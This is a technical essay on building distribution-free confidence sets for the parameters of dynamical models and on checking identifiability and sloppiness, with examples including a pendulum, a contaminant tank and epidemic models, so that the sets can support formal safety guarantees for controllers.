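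When the noise is independent and normal, the sign-perturbed regions can be compared with an exact ellipsoid. In a two-parameter example, they had on average only 20 per cent more area than the ellipsoid with 25 samples and 6 per cent more with 200, even though they do not assume normality. *Sample Complexity of the Sign-Perturbed Sums Method* (Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2024) proves that the region's diameter shrinks with one over the square root of the number of samples, the best rate possible in general. The proof also requires that the noise have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and that the features keep varying in all directions. If the features vary too little for a stable estimate, an engineer can add a penalty on large parameter values. *Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Ridge Regression with PAC Bounds* (Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2026) shows that the coverage stays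 exact with such a penalty, although the bound on the size of the enclosing ellipsoid becomes somewhat looser.

### Exact coverage, awkward shapes

The theorem for linear regression assumes that the features are fixed or at least independent of the noise. The pendulum's features are neither, because a gust changes its later angle and speed. Kolumbán and colleagues describe a more general test that doesn't need this assumption. It requires that the data and a candidate θ together determine the noise, as they do when the sensors record the pendulum's full state. The engineer flips the signs of that noise, uses θ to simulate new trajectories with the same torques, and scores θ on both the real and simulated trajectories. At the true θ all the trajectories are equally plausible, so the ranking argument works as before, even for nonlinear models.

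The shape of the region is harder to control. In linear regression, Csáji and colleagues prove that the region contains the straight line from the least-squares estimate to any of its points. A search outward from the estimate therefore finds the whole boundary. For dynamical systems, the region can split into separate pieces. Kolumbán and colleagues construct an example with two parameters and seven measurements, in which a 50 per cent region has one piece around the estimate and another around parameter values unrelated to the true system. This happens because the score in step 1 is based on the slope of the squared error. The slope is zero at the best fit, but also at local minima and wherever the error curve levels off before falling again, so the test accepts those points too.

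If an engineer finds only the piece of the confidence set around the estimate, that piece has less than the stated coverage. Kolumbán and colleagues think the loss is usually negligible, and in their example it would be negligible if the noise were normal. But judging the loss requires the original data and an assumption about the noise distribution, and the method was meant to avoid such assumptions.

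*Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models* (Szentpéteri, Kovács and Csáji, 2026) replaces the slope-based score with one based on refitting. Its models are weighted sums of functions that have unknown parameters inside them, such as bell curves of unknown position and width. The method refits the whole model to the real data and to each perturbed version, and measures how much better each refit is than the candidate. A poor local minimum scores badly because a much better fit exists elsewhere. In an example with 72 data points, the confidence set from the slope-based score included a separate false region, which the refitting score excluded. The disadvantage is that every candidate requires m nonlinear fits, one per dataset.

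Both scores have exact coverage, and the simulation results are consistent with this. In 10,000 trials with infinite-variance noise, the 95 per cent confidence regions contained the true parameters 94.6 per cent of the time with the slope-based score and 95.1 per cent with refitting. The models' inputs are fixed or independent of the noise, so the result does not directly apply to a system whose noise affects its later states.

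A verifier also needs a description of the region, but each of these tests only shows whether a single θ belongs to it. Testing every combination of 100 values per parameter would take a million tests for the pendulum's three parameters and 10¹⁴ for the seven unknown quantities of the drone in Musavi and colleagues' simulations. For linear regression, Csáji and colleagues compute an ellipsoid that is guaranteed to contain the region. The computation took about 23 seconds for a model with eight parameters and 3,200 samples. The ellipsoid can be much too large when data are scarce. With 200 samples, it was 1.78 times as wide in each dimension as the large-sample ellipsoid, which gives it about 100 times the volume. With 3,200 samples, it was 1.17 times as wide and had 3.5 times the volume. The construction requires the sums to be linear in θ, so it does not carry over to general nonlinear models.

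### Using a limit on the noise

*Set-membership estimation* avoids these difficulties when the engineer knows a firm limit on the size of the noise. It keeps every θ consistent with the data and that limit. Suppose that only the friction coefficient b is unknown, that friction slows the pendulum by b times its speed, and that each measured deceleration is within 0.1 of the true value. A measurement of 0.9 at speed 2 means that b lies between 0.4 and 0.5. A second measurement of 1.8 at speed 4 narrows the range to between 0.425 and 0.475. With three parameters, each measurement confines (a, b, d) to a slab between two parallel planes. The slabs intersect in a convex solid with flat faces, a shape that verification software handles well.

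If the assumed limit on the noise is right, the set contains the true parameters with certainty. The noise need not be random, symmetric or independent, and the features may depend on it in any way. The engineer may also update the set after every measurement and stop whenever it is small enough. A 95 per cent region does not allow this, because the engineer might stop at a moment when the region misses the true parameters.

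Set-membership estimation can also need much less data than least squares, as it did on the simulated pendulum. Musavi and colleagues prove that the set's diameter shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T over T steps, while the error of least squares shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Ten times as much data therefore makes the set about ten times smaller but reduces the least-squares error only about threefold. The set shrinks faster because its size depends on the most extreme disturbances. If the chance that a disturbance falls within a distance h of the limit is proportional to h, the smallest distance from the limit over T steps is typically proportional to 1/T. The proof needs the same conditions on the features and stability as their theorem on least squares, but the bound grows faster with the number of features.

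However, the set shrinks to a point only if the noise comes close to the stated limit. If an engineer doubles the limit to be safe, the set still contains the true parameters but never shrinks to a point. If the limit is too low, the set may exclude the true parameters. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the convergence results for linear systems to limits of any convex shape, which helps when, for example, sideways and forward gusts have different maximum strengths.

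Normal noise has no limit at all. Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, handle it by limiting the average squared size of the noise over the whole record instead of each disturbance. For a single noise variable with variance σ², their set keeps every θ whose average squared residual over N samples is at most

σ² (1 + κ/√N)²

where κ depends on the required confidence. For normal noise and 95 per cent confidence κ is about 3.7, so with 10,000 samples the limit is 7.6 per cent above the variance. The true θ passes whenever the noise itself meets the limit, which happens with at least the stated probability. This argument never mentions the features, so it covers nonlinear systems whose unknown coefficients enter linearly, including the pendulum with its noisy feedback.

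The set shrinks slowly as the number of samples N grows. Its radius shrinks at least as fast as N^(-1/4), and a simulation with three parameters suggests that it shrinks no faster, in which case halving the radius takes 16 times as much data. With the pendulum's 10,000 samples, this is a serious disadvantage compared with an ellipsoid whose radius shrinks as N^(-1/2).

If the true noise variance exceeds the assumed one, the set eventually becomes empty, because no θ can explain residuals that large. Users can therefore detect that they have assumed too little noise. Brändle and colleagues tested this on a linear oscillator by raising the noise's standard deviation 10 per cent above the assumed value. Their set became empty, while a competing ellipsoid did not, and it contained the true parameters in 93 per cent of runs instead of 95. With only 100 runs that shortfall could be chance, but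 users could not have detected a larger one from the ellipsoid either. Overestimating the variance leaves the guarantee valid, but the set then stops shrinking before it reaches a point.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the noise must satisfy | Coverage for nonlinear models | Proved only in narrower cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher ellipsoid, likelihood-ratio region | Independent, finite variance | Approximate, for large samples | Exact coverage: linear regression with normal noise |
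| Sign-perturbed sums | Independent, symmetric | Exact, if θ and the data determine the noise | Connected region, enclosing ellipsoid, square-root rate: linear regression |
| Set membership, bounded noise | Never exceeds a known limit | Certain | 1/T rate: coefficients enter linearly, smooth features, noise reaches its limit |
| Set membership, unbounded noise | Independent, light tails, known bound on variance | At least the stated level, if coefficients enter linearly | Fourth-root rate: also needs data that excite every feature |

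For the pendulum, set membership with a defensible noise limit looks like the best choice. The limit is an assumption about a physical quantity that an engineer can investigate separately, for instance by recording the motor's jitter. The resulting set also has a convenient shape.

### From parameters to reachable states

The verifier must use the confidence set to bound the pendulum's motion. For one θ, the *reachable set* contains every state the pendulum could enter during the run under any allowed disturbance. To compute it, the verifier starts with the possible initial states, applies the controller and the equation of motion, adds every allowed disturbance, and repeats these steps on the result. It does this for every θ in the confidence set and takes the union of the reachable sets. If no state in the union lies beyond 60 degrees, the controller is safe whenever the confidence set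 contains the true θ, so the guarantee holds with a probability at least as high as the set's coverage.

Uncertainty about a parameter can change the verifier's decision even without friction, torque or noise. Under those conditions, a pendulum of length l that passes the bottom at 3 radians per second climbs to the angle whose cosine is 1 − 9l/2g. For an estimated length of 1 metre, that is 57.3 degrees. If the confidence set contains lengths from 0.95 to 1.05 metres, the peak lies between 55.7 and 58.8 degrees, and the verifier can approve the swing. If the set also contains 1.1 metres, the peak could be 60.3 degrees, and the verifier must refuse, even though the swing is safe at the estimated length.

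Unbounded noise would make every angle reachable. The verifier can instead assume the noise stays within a bound it is very unlikely to exceed, and add the chance of exceeding it to the total probability of failure. Over 1,000 steps of normally distributed noise, a bound of 4.9 standard deviations adds about 0.001.

*Bond strength uncertainty quantification via confidence intervals for nondestructive evaluation* (2025) applies the same logic to glued composite parts. It builds a confidence set for the parameters and then finds the lowest and highest bond strength over that set, subject to physical constraints. The same set can give intervals for any number of quantities that depend on the parameters without losing coverage, because every interval contains its true value whenever the set contains the true parameters.

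A confidence set can support a safety guarantee only if it covers all the parameters jointly. Three separate 95 per cent intervals may all contain their true values only 85 per cent of the time. The same problem affects predictions over time. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023) distinguishes a band that contains the true curve at a given moment from one that contains the entire curve, and reports that coverage of the entire curve is harder to achieve. Guaranteeing a limit of 60 degrees for a whole run requires a band that contains the entire curve. A joint set provides one if the verifier follows the trajectory for every θ in the set from start to finish.

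The set contains infinitely many values of θ, so testing a few thousand samples may uncover a violation but can't prove that there is none. A verifier can instead divide the set into small boxes and compute, for each box, an enclosure of all the motions its parameter values allow. It must keep the parameters fixed along each motion, for example by treating them as extra state variables that never change. Otherwise the rod could again change length in mid-swing.

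Every enclosure adds some width, which can determine whether safety can be guaranteed. In the frictionless swing, rod lengths from 0.95 to 1.05 metres were safe. Widening that interval by a factor of 1.78, as enclosure did in each dimension of the eight-parameter model with 200 samples, would raise the maximum length to 1.089 metres, and a rod that long would peak at the 60-degree limit.

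## Can the available measurements determine the parameters at all?

A confidence set with exact coverage can still be useless to a verifier, because it may be unbounded in some direction no matter how much data the engineer collects. This happens when different parameter values produce the same measurements. If no two values do, the model is *identifiable* from those measurements.

*Structural identifiability* assumes perfect data, with no noise and a reading at every instant. Let y(t; θ, x₀) be the output that the sensors would record if the parameters were θ and the system started in state x₀. The i-th parameter is globally identifiable if, for almost every θ and x₀ and for all alternatives θ′ and x₀′,

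y(t; θ′, x₀′) = y(t; θ, x₀) at all times t implies θ′ᵢ = θᵢ

"Almost every" excludes special cases, such as a pendulum hanging still, where the measurements give no information about the parameters. A parameter is locally identifiable if the condition holds for alternatives close to the true values, so that only isolated values can fit. If a parameter is not even locally identifiable, a continuous range of values fits perfect data equally well.

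*Practical identifiability* concerns whether the noisy, finite data at hand can determine the parameters. It still has no generally accepted definition, as *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) points out. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) requires every parameter to have a finite confidence interval. That is a low standard for a safety guarantee, because a finite interval can still be very wide, such as from ten grams to ten tonnes.

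### The pendulum without its motor

The pendulum's equation of motion has three coefficients, a = g/l, b = c/Ml² and d = 1/Ml². If the engineer knows gravity and the torque, these coefficients give the length l = g/a, the friction coefficient c = b/d and the mass M = a²/(g²d). With the motor off, d drops out of the equation. The length still follows from a, but b gives only the ratio of friction to mass. A 1-kilogram pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.2 swings exactly like a 2-kilogram one of the same length with a coefficient of 0.4.

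| What the engineer knows | What perfect data determine |
|---|---|
| Gravity and a freely varied torque | l, M and c |
| Gravity, with no torque applied | l and c/M |
| A freely varied torque, but not gravity | g/l, Ml² and c |
| Gravity and a torque that is always −k times the speed | l and (c + k)/M |

The last row matters for data from a pendulum that is already under control. A braking torque proportional to speed has the same effect as extra friction, so data collected under that torque can't determine the mass, however long the motor runs.

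Suppose the engineer has recorded only free swings of a frictionless 1-metre pendulum, and wants to certify that a controller will keep it within 60 degrees when it starts from rest and the controller pushes with a constant 2 newton metres. The pendulum peaks at the angle φ, in radians, for which (1 − cos φ)/φ equals the torque divided by Mgl. The peak is 24 degrees for a mass of 1 kilogram, 50 degrees for half a kilogram and 65 degrees for 0.4 kilograms. All three masses fit the free swings perfectly, and would fit any further free swings equally well, so the verifier must refuse the controller. It must refuse a much gentler push too, because that push would still carry the pendulum past 60 degrees if the mass were small enough.

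The table of 50,000 rows has the same gap, but the gap is easy to see there because the rows for non-zero torque are empty. A program that fits l, M and c to free swings will usually still return a mass, but that mass depends on where the program started its search.

### Testing the equations before collecting data

The pendulum's ambiguity is visible at a glance, but most are not, especially when the sensors record only part of the state. One standard test eliminates the unmeasured quantities. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, applies it to a drug that enters the blood at a known rate u, passes into tissue at rate p, returns at rate q and leaves the body from the blood at rate e. With x for the amount in the blood and y for the measured amount in the tissue, the model is

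x′ = −(e + p)x + qy + u
y′ = px − qy

where a prime denotes the rate of change. The test has four steps:

1. Solve the second equation for the unmeasured quantity: x = (y′ + qy)/p.
2. Differentiate the result: x′ = (y″ + qy′)/p.
3. Substitute both into the first equation. This leaves an *input-output equation*, which contains only measured or known quantities: y″ + (e + p + q)y′ + eq y = pu.
4. Find which parameters the coefficients determine. Perfect data with a varied input fix all three coefficients, which give p, the sum e + q and the product eq.

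The sum and product determine the two values but not which is e and which is q. Alsammani simulated the model with e = 1 and q = 2 and then with the values swapped, and the tissue curves differed by about one part in 10¹³. A confidence set for this model has two separate pieces, and a search outward from one estimate would find only one of them. Measuring the blood instead of the tissue removes the ambiguity. Without the drug input, either measurement gives only two coefficients for three unknown rates, and none of the rates is identifiable.

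Step 4 fails when a single experiment does not determine the coefficients, for instance because a measured quantity stays constant. Alsammani reports that an older program, DAISY, can then classify a parameter as globally identifiable even though two values fit. The current Julia package StructuralIdentifiability.jl checks for this case and prints a warning.

The other main family of tests expands the output as a power series in time and checks whether the coefficients determine the parameters. In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) used such a test on biochemical models with up to 28 equations and 48 parameters, and found every model at least locally identifiable.

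A model's size does not reliably predict how long the elimination test takes. Alsammani's models, with at most five state variables, took less than 0.2 seconds each. In older benchmarks that the tutorial cites, a model with 12 state variables and 22 parameters took about 40 seconds, one with four state variables and seven parameters took 400, and one with 15 state variables did not finish in five hours. Wieland and colleagues describe a faster method that starts with a numerical screen. They used it to repair a model with 21 state variables and 75 parameters within minutes. They no longer consider structural identifiability a bottleneck, which seems right for models of a few dozen equations.

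StructuralIdentifiability.jl accepts only ratios of polynomials, so it cannot handle the sine in the pendulum equation directly. The usual remedy is to treat the sine and cosine of the angle as two extra state variables, s and k, with s′ = k × speed and k′ = −s × speed. But these equations do not require that s² + k² = 1. Doubling s and k while halving a therefore leaves the measured angle unchanged, and the software would wrongly report that the length is not identifiable. Declaring s and k as measured outputs solves the problem, and is justified because both can be calculated from the measured angle. Alsammani describes a similar false alarm in a growth model.

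Partial measurements can still determine some combinations of a model's parameters and state variables. Demin, Pogudin and Rackauckas (2026), in *Observable functions of rational ODE models and how to find them*, give an algorithm that finds every combination that perfect data determine. It took between 0.2 and 356 seconds on their test models. One example is an electric motor with a known voltage, a measured speed and six unknown constants, including inertia and friction. The data determine only three combinations of these constants, which are enough to predict the speed at any voltage. But the same speeds are compatible with currents of any scale, so speed data alone cannot support a guarantee that the motor will not overheat. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) examines what data can determine about unknown functions, such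 as a friction law of unknown shape, rather than unknown constants.

### Reading a profile likelihood

A model that passes the structural test can still have parameters that real data don't determine. Profile likelihood tests for this by fixing one parameter at a range of values, refitting the others each time, and plotting the best log-likelihood against the fixed value. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval contains every value at which the curve is less than 1.92 below its peak, where 1.92 is half the chi-squared threshold for one parameter.

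If the profile falls past the threshold on both sides, the interval is finite. If the profile is flat, every value fits equally well and the interval is unbounded. The mass of a freely swinging pendulum has a flat profile, because the friction can be refitted in proportion to any mass to give the same motion. If the profile falls past the threshold on one side but levels off above it on the other, the interval has only one end. More data of the same kind can eventually make such an interval finite, but not when the profile is flat.

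The pendulum's motor can produce all of these shapes. Take a 1-metre, 1-kilogram pendulum, 100 seconds of data and the same noise as before, and suppose the estimates happen to be right. If the torque varies with a typical size of 0.1 newton metres, the standard error of d is 0.1 and the interval for the mass runs from 0.84 to 1.24 kilograms. If the typical torque is only 0.01, the standard error is 1, as large as d itself. The profile then crosses the threshold at 0.34 kilograms on the light side, but on the heavy side it levels off just 0.5 below its peak, so the data set no upper limit on the mass. (An interval from the Fisher information matrix would end at 2.96 kilograms, a limit that the data do not support.)

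The constant push of 2 newton metres is unsafe for masses below 0.43 kilograms, so the verifier can approve it using the data from the stronger torque but not the data from the weaker one. The missing upper limit would matter for a controller that has to stop a moving pendulum, because a heavier pendulum is harder to stop.

### Two fits of one dengue epidemic

*Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* (Kao and Eisenberg, 2018) shows how this problem can change a public health decision. They fitted a model of people, adult mosquitoes and immature mosquitoes to weekly dengue cases from the 2010 epidemic in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Health authorities record only some infections, so a large population at risk with a low reporting rate can produce the same case counts as a small one with a high rate. Kao and Eisenberg therefore merged the reporting rate and the population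 at risk into one parameter, and did the same with some similar groups of parameters. The resulting model passed the structural identifiability tests.

It still had six parameters to fit, and their profiles were all so shallow that none gave a finite interval within biologically realistic limits. Kao and Eisenberg then took two parameter sets that fitted the epidemic almost equally well and simulated removing 10 per cent of immature mosquitoes every day. The epidemic barely shrank with one set and died out early with the other.

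The two fitted parameter sets probably predict different outcomes because they differ in the rate at which immature mosquitoes die or mature. In one set that rate is already 4.18 per day, so removing another 0.1 per day makes little difference. In the other it is 0.15 per day, and the programme raises it by two thirds. Yet the basic reproduction number, the average number of people infected by one case in a fully susceptible population, is nearly the same in both sets, at 1.30 and 1.33. A verifier asked whether the programme would end the outbreak would approve it under one set and reject it under the other, and the case counts could not show which set was correct.

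Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, found a similar ambiguity in Italian data. They fitted a nine-compartment model 500 times from different starting points and kept the 40 fits with a relative error of at most 1.4 per cent. All 40 matched the official counts of people in home isolation, in hospital, recovered and dead, but their estimates of the number of undetected infections differed widely.

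### What each remedy costs

Measuring something new is the most direct remedy. Gallo and colleagues prove that measuring another variable never makes the parameters harder to identify, using a criterion based on the least noticeable change in the parameters. But it may not help enough. When Kao and Eisenberg added simulated, noise-free daily counts of larvae, adult mosquitoes and infected mosquitoes, the profile they examined most closely still stayed below the threshold over a very wide range. The new measurement has to separate the parameters that compensate for each other. Sometimes one reading is enough, as when the engineer takes the mass off the pendulum and weighs it. When only a few isolated values fit, knowing which of two rates is larger may settle the question.

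An engineer who cannot add a sensor may be able to distinguish parameter values by changing the input. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (Liu, Maini and Baker, 2025) considers cells that divide and die while a limited food supply restrains their growth. A division rate of 0.45 per hour with a death rate of 0.15 gives the same growth curve as rates of 0.6 and 0.3 with a larger food supply. Changing the supply by a known amount partway through the experiment separates the two cases. Liu and colleagues choose the size, start and duration of the change to make the profile-likelihood interval as narrow as possible. Their calculation requires a guess at the parameters being measured, so a poor guess can produce a poor experiment. *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise* (2025) optimises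 the times of the readings instead, which can narrow an interval but cannot distinguish parameter values that give identical curves.

A designed input is also risky for a system that must stay safe, because the engineer must apply it before the guarantee exists. A national epidemic doesn't allow a gradual approach, but a pendulum does. A constant torque of 0.1 newton metres, applied from rest, keeps any 1-metre pendulum heavier than 22 grams below 60 degrees. An engineer who is sure the mass is above 22 grams can apply that torque, narrow the range of possible masses and then push harder.

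Combining parameters is easy, but it limits what the model can predict. With data from free swings alone, the engineer can replace l, M and c with a and b and obtain a finite confidence set, but can then certify the pendulum only for free swinging. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (Browning and Simpson, 2022) describes the same trade-off for tumour growth. Models with two to eight parameters produced visually indistinguishable fits to the same simulated measurements of tumour size. The data can determine both parameters of the simplest model, but that model leaves out oxygen and nutrients, so it cannot predict what happens when their supply changes. Browning and Simpson keep the complex models and study which combinations of their parameters correspond to each parameter of the simple one.

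The remaining remedy is to use outside knowledge to fix some parameters or limit their range. Kao and Eisenberg had to fix at least four of their six parameters before the data could determine the rest. Fixing a parameter at a single value removes its uncertainty from the confidence set, so a guarantee should use a range instead. If the pendulum's mass is known to be at least half a kilogram, the verifier can approve the push of 2 newton metres without any torque data.

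Bayesian priors are no substitute for such knowledge. Alsammani notes that when the data do not constrain a combination of parameters, the result for that combination reflects the prior. Gallo and colleagues tested a Bayesian method with flat priors on simulated epidemic data. It greatly underestimated the number of people infected without symptoms, while ordinary least squares overestimated it.

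If a prior bound on an unidentifiable parameter is wrong, the data may not reveal the error. An engineer who assumes too little noise may discover the mistake because no parameters fit the data. But if the engineer wrongly assumes that the mass is at least half a kilogram, the model will still fit the measured swings perfectly as long as the motor stays off.

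## Do poorly determined parameters weaken the prediction that matters?

A poorly determined parameter does no harm if the safety property hardly depends on it. Data from free swings can't determine the pendulum's mass, but a model fitted to that data still predicts further free swings accurately. Many models with dozens of parameters show a milder version of this, which physicists call *sloppiness*. Their predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and very weakly on the rest, with sensitivities that span many orders of magnitude.

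### Two decay rates and one sensor

A sum of two decaying exponentials is enough to show it. Suppose a sealed tank holds equal amounts of two contaminants that break down at unknown rates a and b. A sensor measures only the total, as a fraction of the starting amount:

y(t) = ½e^(−at) + ½e^(−bt)

The true rates are 0.2 per hour (the slower rate, *a*) and 0.4 per hour. The sensor takes a reading every minute for an hour, each with a standard error of 0.01.

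The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values. It is most useful here in terms of the logarithms of the rates, because a step then represents a percentage change in the rates, whatever their units. Its diagonal entries are 1,519.85 for log a and 4,536.03 for log b, and the off-diagonal entry is 2,623.46. Its eigenvectors point along the axes of the confidence ellipse, and the standard error along each axis is one over the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

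| Direction | Change in the rates | Eigenvalue | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff | Both rise together | 6,054 | 1.3 per cent |
| Sloppy | One rises, the other falls | 1.9 | A factor of about 2 |

Writing the rates as m − d and m + d shows the cause. The total is then e^(−mt) cosh(dt), which is close to e^(−mt)(1 + d²t²/2) when dt is small. The average rate m affects the total from the first minute, but the half-difference d affects it only through d²t²/2, which reaches 0.005 at the end of the hour, half the error of a single reading.

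If the estimates are right, the 95 per cent likelihood-ratio region includes values from 0.05 to 0.30 for the slower rate and from 0.29 to 0.60 for the faster. Yet every pair of rates in the region predicts the total to within 1 percentage point throughout the first hour, because the errors in the two rates offset each other. A verifier must account for this relationship. If it received only the two separate intervals, it would have to allow any total from 64 to 85 per cent at the end of the hour, when the true figure is 74 per cent.

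### Seventeen models from biology

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, looked for this pattern in 17 published models of circadian rhythms, metabolism, cell signalling and similar processes. The models are sets of differential equations, with parameter counts ranging from about ten to more than 200. For each model, they calculated how much the time courses of all the molecules change as the parameters move away from their published values. In all but one model the eigenvalues spanned a factor of more than a million, so the longest axis of the ellipsoid was over a thousand times as long as the shortest. The eigenvalues were also spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between the parameter combinations that matter and those that don't.

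One of the models describes how rat cells respond to two growth factors. Earlier work had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments, but every parameter's 95 per cent interval still covered more than a factor of 50. Yet the parameter sets that fitted the data gave very similar predictions of how active a protein called ERK would become after a stimulus when one branch of the pathway was blocked. Experiments had confirmed some of the model's other predictions.

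Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how precisely someone would have to measure each parameter separately to predict ERK as tightly as the original fit did. The prediction involves 24 parameters, and each would need to be known to within 25 per cent. If 23 were measured that well and the last were known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would be useless, even though every parameter would be better known than after the original fit. The original fit predicts ERK better because fitting the parameters jointly leaves errors that cancel in the model's output, whereas the errors in separate measurements are unrelated.

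### Fewer directions than parameters

The data may therefore have to determine less than the number of parameters suggests. Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, discuss a 48-parameter model of how fruit-fly embryos form segments. About one random choice of parameters in 200 produces the right pattern. That success rate would be surprising if all 48 parameters mattered equally, because each would need a 90 per cent chance of landing on an acceptable value. If only five combinations of parameters matter, each needs only a 35 per cent chance.

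Modellers can sometimes remove the sloppy parameter combinations. The manifold boundary approximation method takes the sloppiest combination to a limit, for instance by making a reaction infinitely fast, then rewrites the equations without it and repeats. This reduced the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 18, and the smaller model could still explain the original observations. *Strategic model reduction by analysing model sloppiness* (Vollert, Drovandi and colleagues, 2022) instead deletes whole mechanisms that barely affect the fit. It simplified a model of coral growth, which had 20 unknown parameters and only 16 data points, without losing predictive accuracy.

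A model with fewer parameters is also easier to verify. The threshold for a joint 95 per cent region is 65 with 48 parameters and 29 with 18, so a prediction interval taken from the 48-parameter region is about 1.5 times as wide, other things being equal. Sloppy parameter combinations also add dimensions that the verifier has to search, even if they don't affect the property being verified.

### The dispute over experiments

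Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should focus on predictions rather than parameter values. Even ideal data, with 100 times as many points as parameters, left many parameters in most of their models uncertain by more than 100 per cent.

Chis and colleagues object that sloppiness depends on the ratio between eigenvalues, while the precision of an estimate depends on their size. An experiment that halves every axis of the ellipsoid improves every estimate but leaves the ratio unchanged. In the tank, a sensor ten times as precise would multiply both eigenvalues by 100, which would leave the model exactly as sloppy but reduce the standard error of the slower rate to about 6 per cent. Chis and colleagues designed experiments for a simulated chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters and reduced the average confidence interval to 4.7 per cent, although the model was still sloppy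 by their criterion. A sloppy spectrum is therefore a reason to check identifiability, but it cannot replace that check.

In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) simulated 164,500 possible experiments on the growth-factor model, combining different doses of the two growth factors with hundredfold changes in the levels of up to three proteins. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10 per cent. Five experiments, chosen by repeatedly adding whichever contributed most, were enough to determine all 48 parameters that well. Twenty experiments chosen at random were not enough, and neither were the 20 that were most informative individually.

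The five work because they put the cell's enzymes into different regimes. An enzyme's reaction rate is

v = k E S / (K + S)

where S is the concentration of the substance it acts on, E the amount of enzyme, and k and K are constants. When S is far below K, the rate is close to (kE/K)S and the data determine only the ratio k/K, if E is known. Raising S well above K makes the rate level off at kE, which gives k separately.

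*Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”* attributes part of the improvement to a much larger effective number of data points. A more serious difficulty is that Apgar and colleagues assumed the equations were right. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, tested what happens when the equations are slightly wrong. They built a 70-parameter version of the model to stand in for reality. In this version each enzyme first binds its target and then converts it, whereas the original used the single formula above. They chose the constants so that the formula should have been accurate to within 10 per cent for every reaction. Then they simulated the five designed experiments with the detailed model and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

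With about 7,000 data points, a good fit should have had a sum of squared errors, in units of the noise, of about 7,000, but no fit got below 96,000. After allowing for this misfit, the parameters were still known to within about 40 per cent, compared with a factor of a million before, but the model's effective error bars were so wide that they covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes. The designed experiments had made the results depend on the sloppy parameter combinations, but also on the binding steps that the model omitted.

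White and colleagues found the same effect in real data on how intestinal cells in mice survive radiation. A six-parameter model of DNA repair fit 19 experiments reasonably well and explained why a large dose followed by a small one had a different effect from the reverse order. When they added experiments chosen to determine its parameters more precisely, bringing the total to 35, the estimated model error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the measurement noise, and the refitted model could no longer reproduce the effect of dose order.

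They conclude that a model of such a system may predict better when its parameters are poorly determined. That is true for predictions close to the original experiments. For a safety guarantee, though, the poor fit to the designed experiments is useful because it revealed that the 48-parameter model was wrong about the wider range of conditions. The model was already wrong before anyone ran those experiments, and a certificate covering those conditions would have been wrong too. Finding the error is better than having precise parameters in a model nobody had tested under those conditions.

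### Twenty hours later

Transtrum, one of White's co-authors, states in lecture slides from 2017 that for poorly determined parameters to be harmless, the predicted experiment must carry the same information as the existing data. Safety properties often fail to meet this requirement because they concern situations that engineers avoid when collecting data.

Suppose workers may open the tank after 20 hours if less than 10 per cent of the contaminants remains. By then the faster contaminant has almost gone, and the fraction remaining is close to ½e^(−20a), which depends only on the slower rate, a. The first hour's data left that rate uncertain by a factor of six. At the true rates, 0.9 per cent would remain. Across the 95 per cent region, however, the prediction ranges from 0.2 to 20 per cent, so the verifier must refuse permission, even though predictions from the same region were accurate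 to within 1 percentage point for the first hour.

A common shortcut would miss the danger. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, give the usual linear approximation for the variance of a prediction, which along the axes of the ellipsoid becomes

variance = Σ (slope along axis k)² / (eigenvalue k)

A small eigenvalue adds little uncertainty to a prediction if the slope along its axis is also small. In the tank, the slope along the sloppy axis is 0.0018 for the total at half an hour and 0.031 for the total at 20 hours, 17 times as large. The formula therefore identifies the right direction but underestimates the uncertainty. With the same 95 per cent threshold, it puts the upper limit at 6 per cent, so the workers would open a tank that could still hold 20 per cent. The approximation fails because it treats the region as an ellipse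 and the prediction as a straight line, and neither is accurate over a sixfold range. In the growth-factor model, it instead greatly overstated the uncertainty of one prediction.

Removing the sloppy combination would be worse still. A model with one decay rate for both contaminants fits the first hour almost perfectly. The best rate is 0.296 per hour, and with noise-free readings it adds only 0.14 to the sum of squared errors, which is far too little to detect. The model then predicts, with 95 per cent confidence, that between 0.24 and 0.30 per cent will remain after 20 hours, but the true figure is about three times the upper limit. Both the prediction and the true figure are below 10 per cent, so the error doesn't change the result under the 10 per cent rule. If the limit were 0.5 per cent, however, a tank that breaks it would be certified on the basis of the reduced model. A reduced model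 therefore has to preserve the property being verified as well as fit the data.

The stiff combinations can change with the conditions. Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues (2022) show this for the enzyme formula, with E also unknown, in *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations*. Data at high S determine the product kE and leave K free, while data at low S determine kE/K. Five readings from either regime are not enough to determine the rate in the other. The stiff combinations can also change in larger models. In a model of a bacterial circadian clock, Daniels and colleagues found that the region of acceptable parameters rotates and shifts as the temperature changes.

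As with the pendulum, the verifier should evaluate the property over the whole confidence set. For the tank, it finds the largest value of y(20) over all pairs (a, b) in the region and compares it with the limit. The individual parameters don't need narrow intervals, and uncertainty along a direction that doesn't affect the property doesn't loosen the bound.

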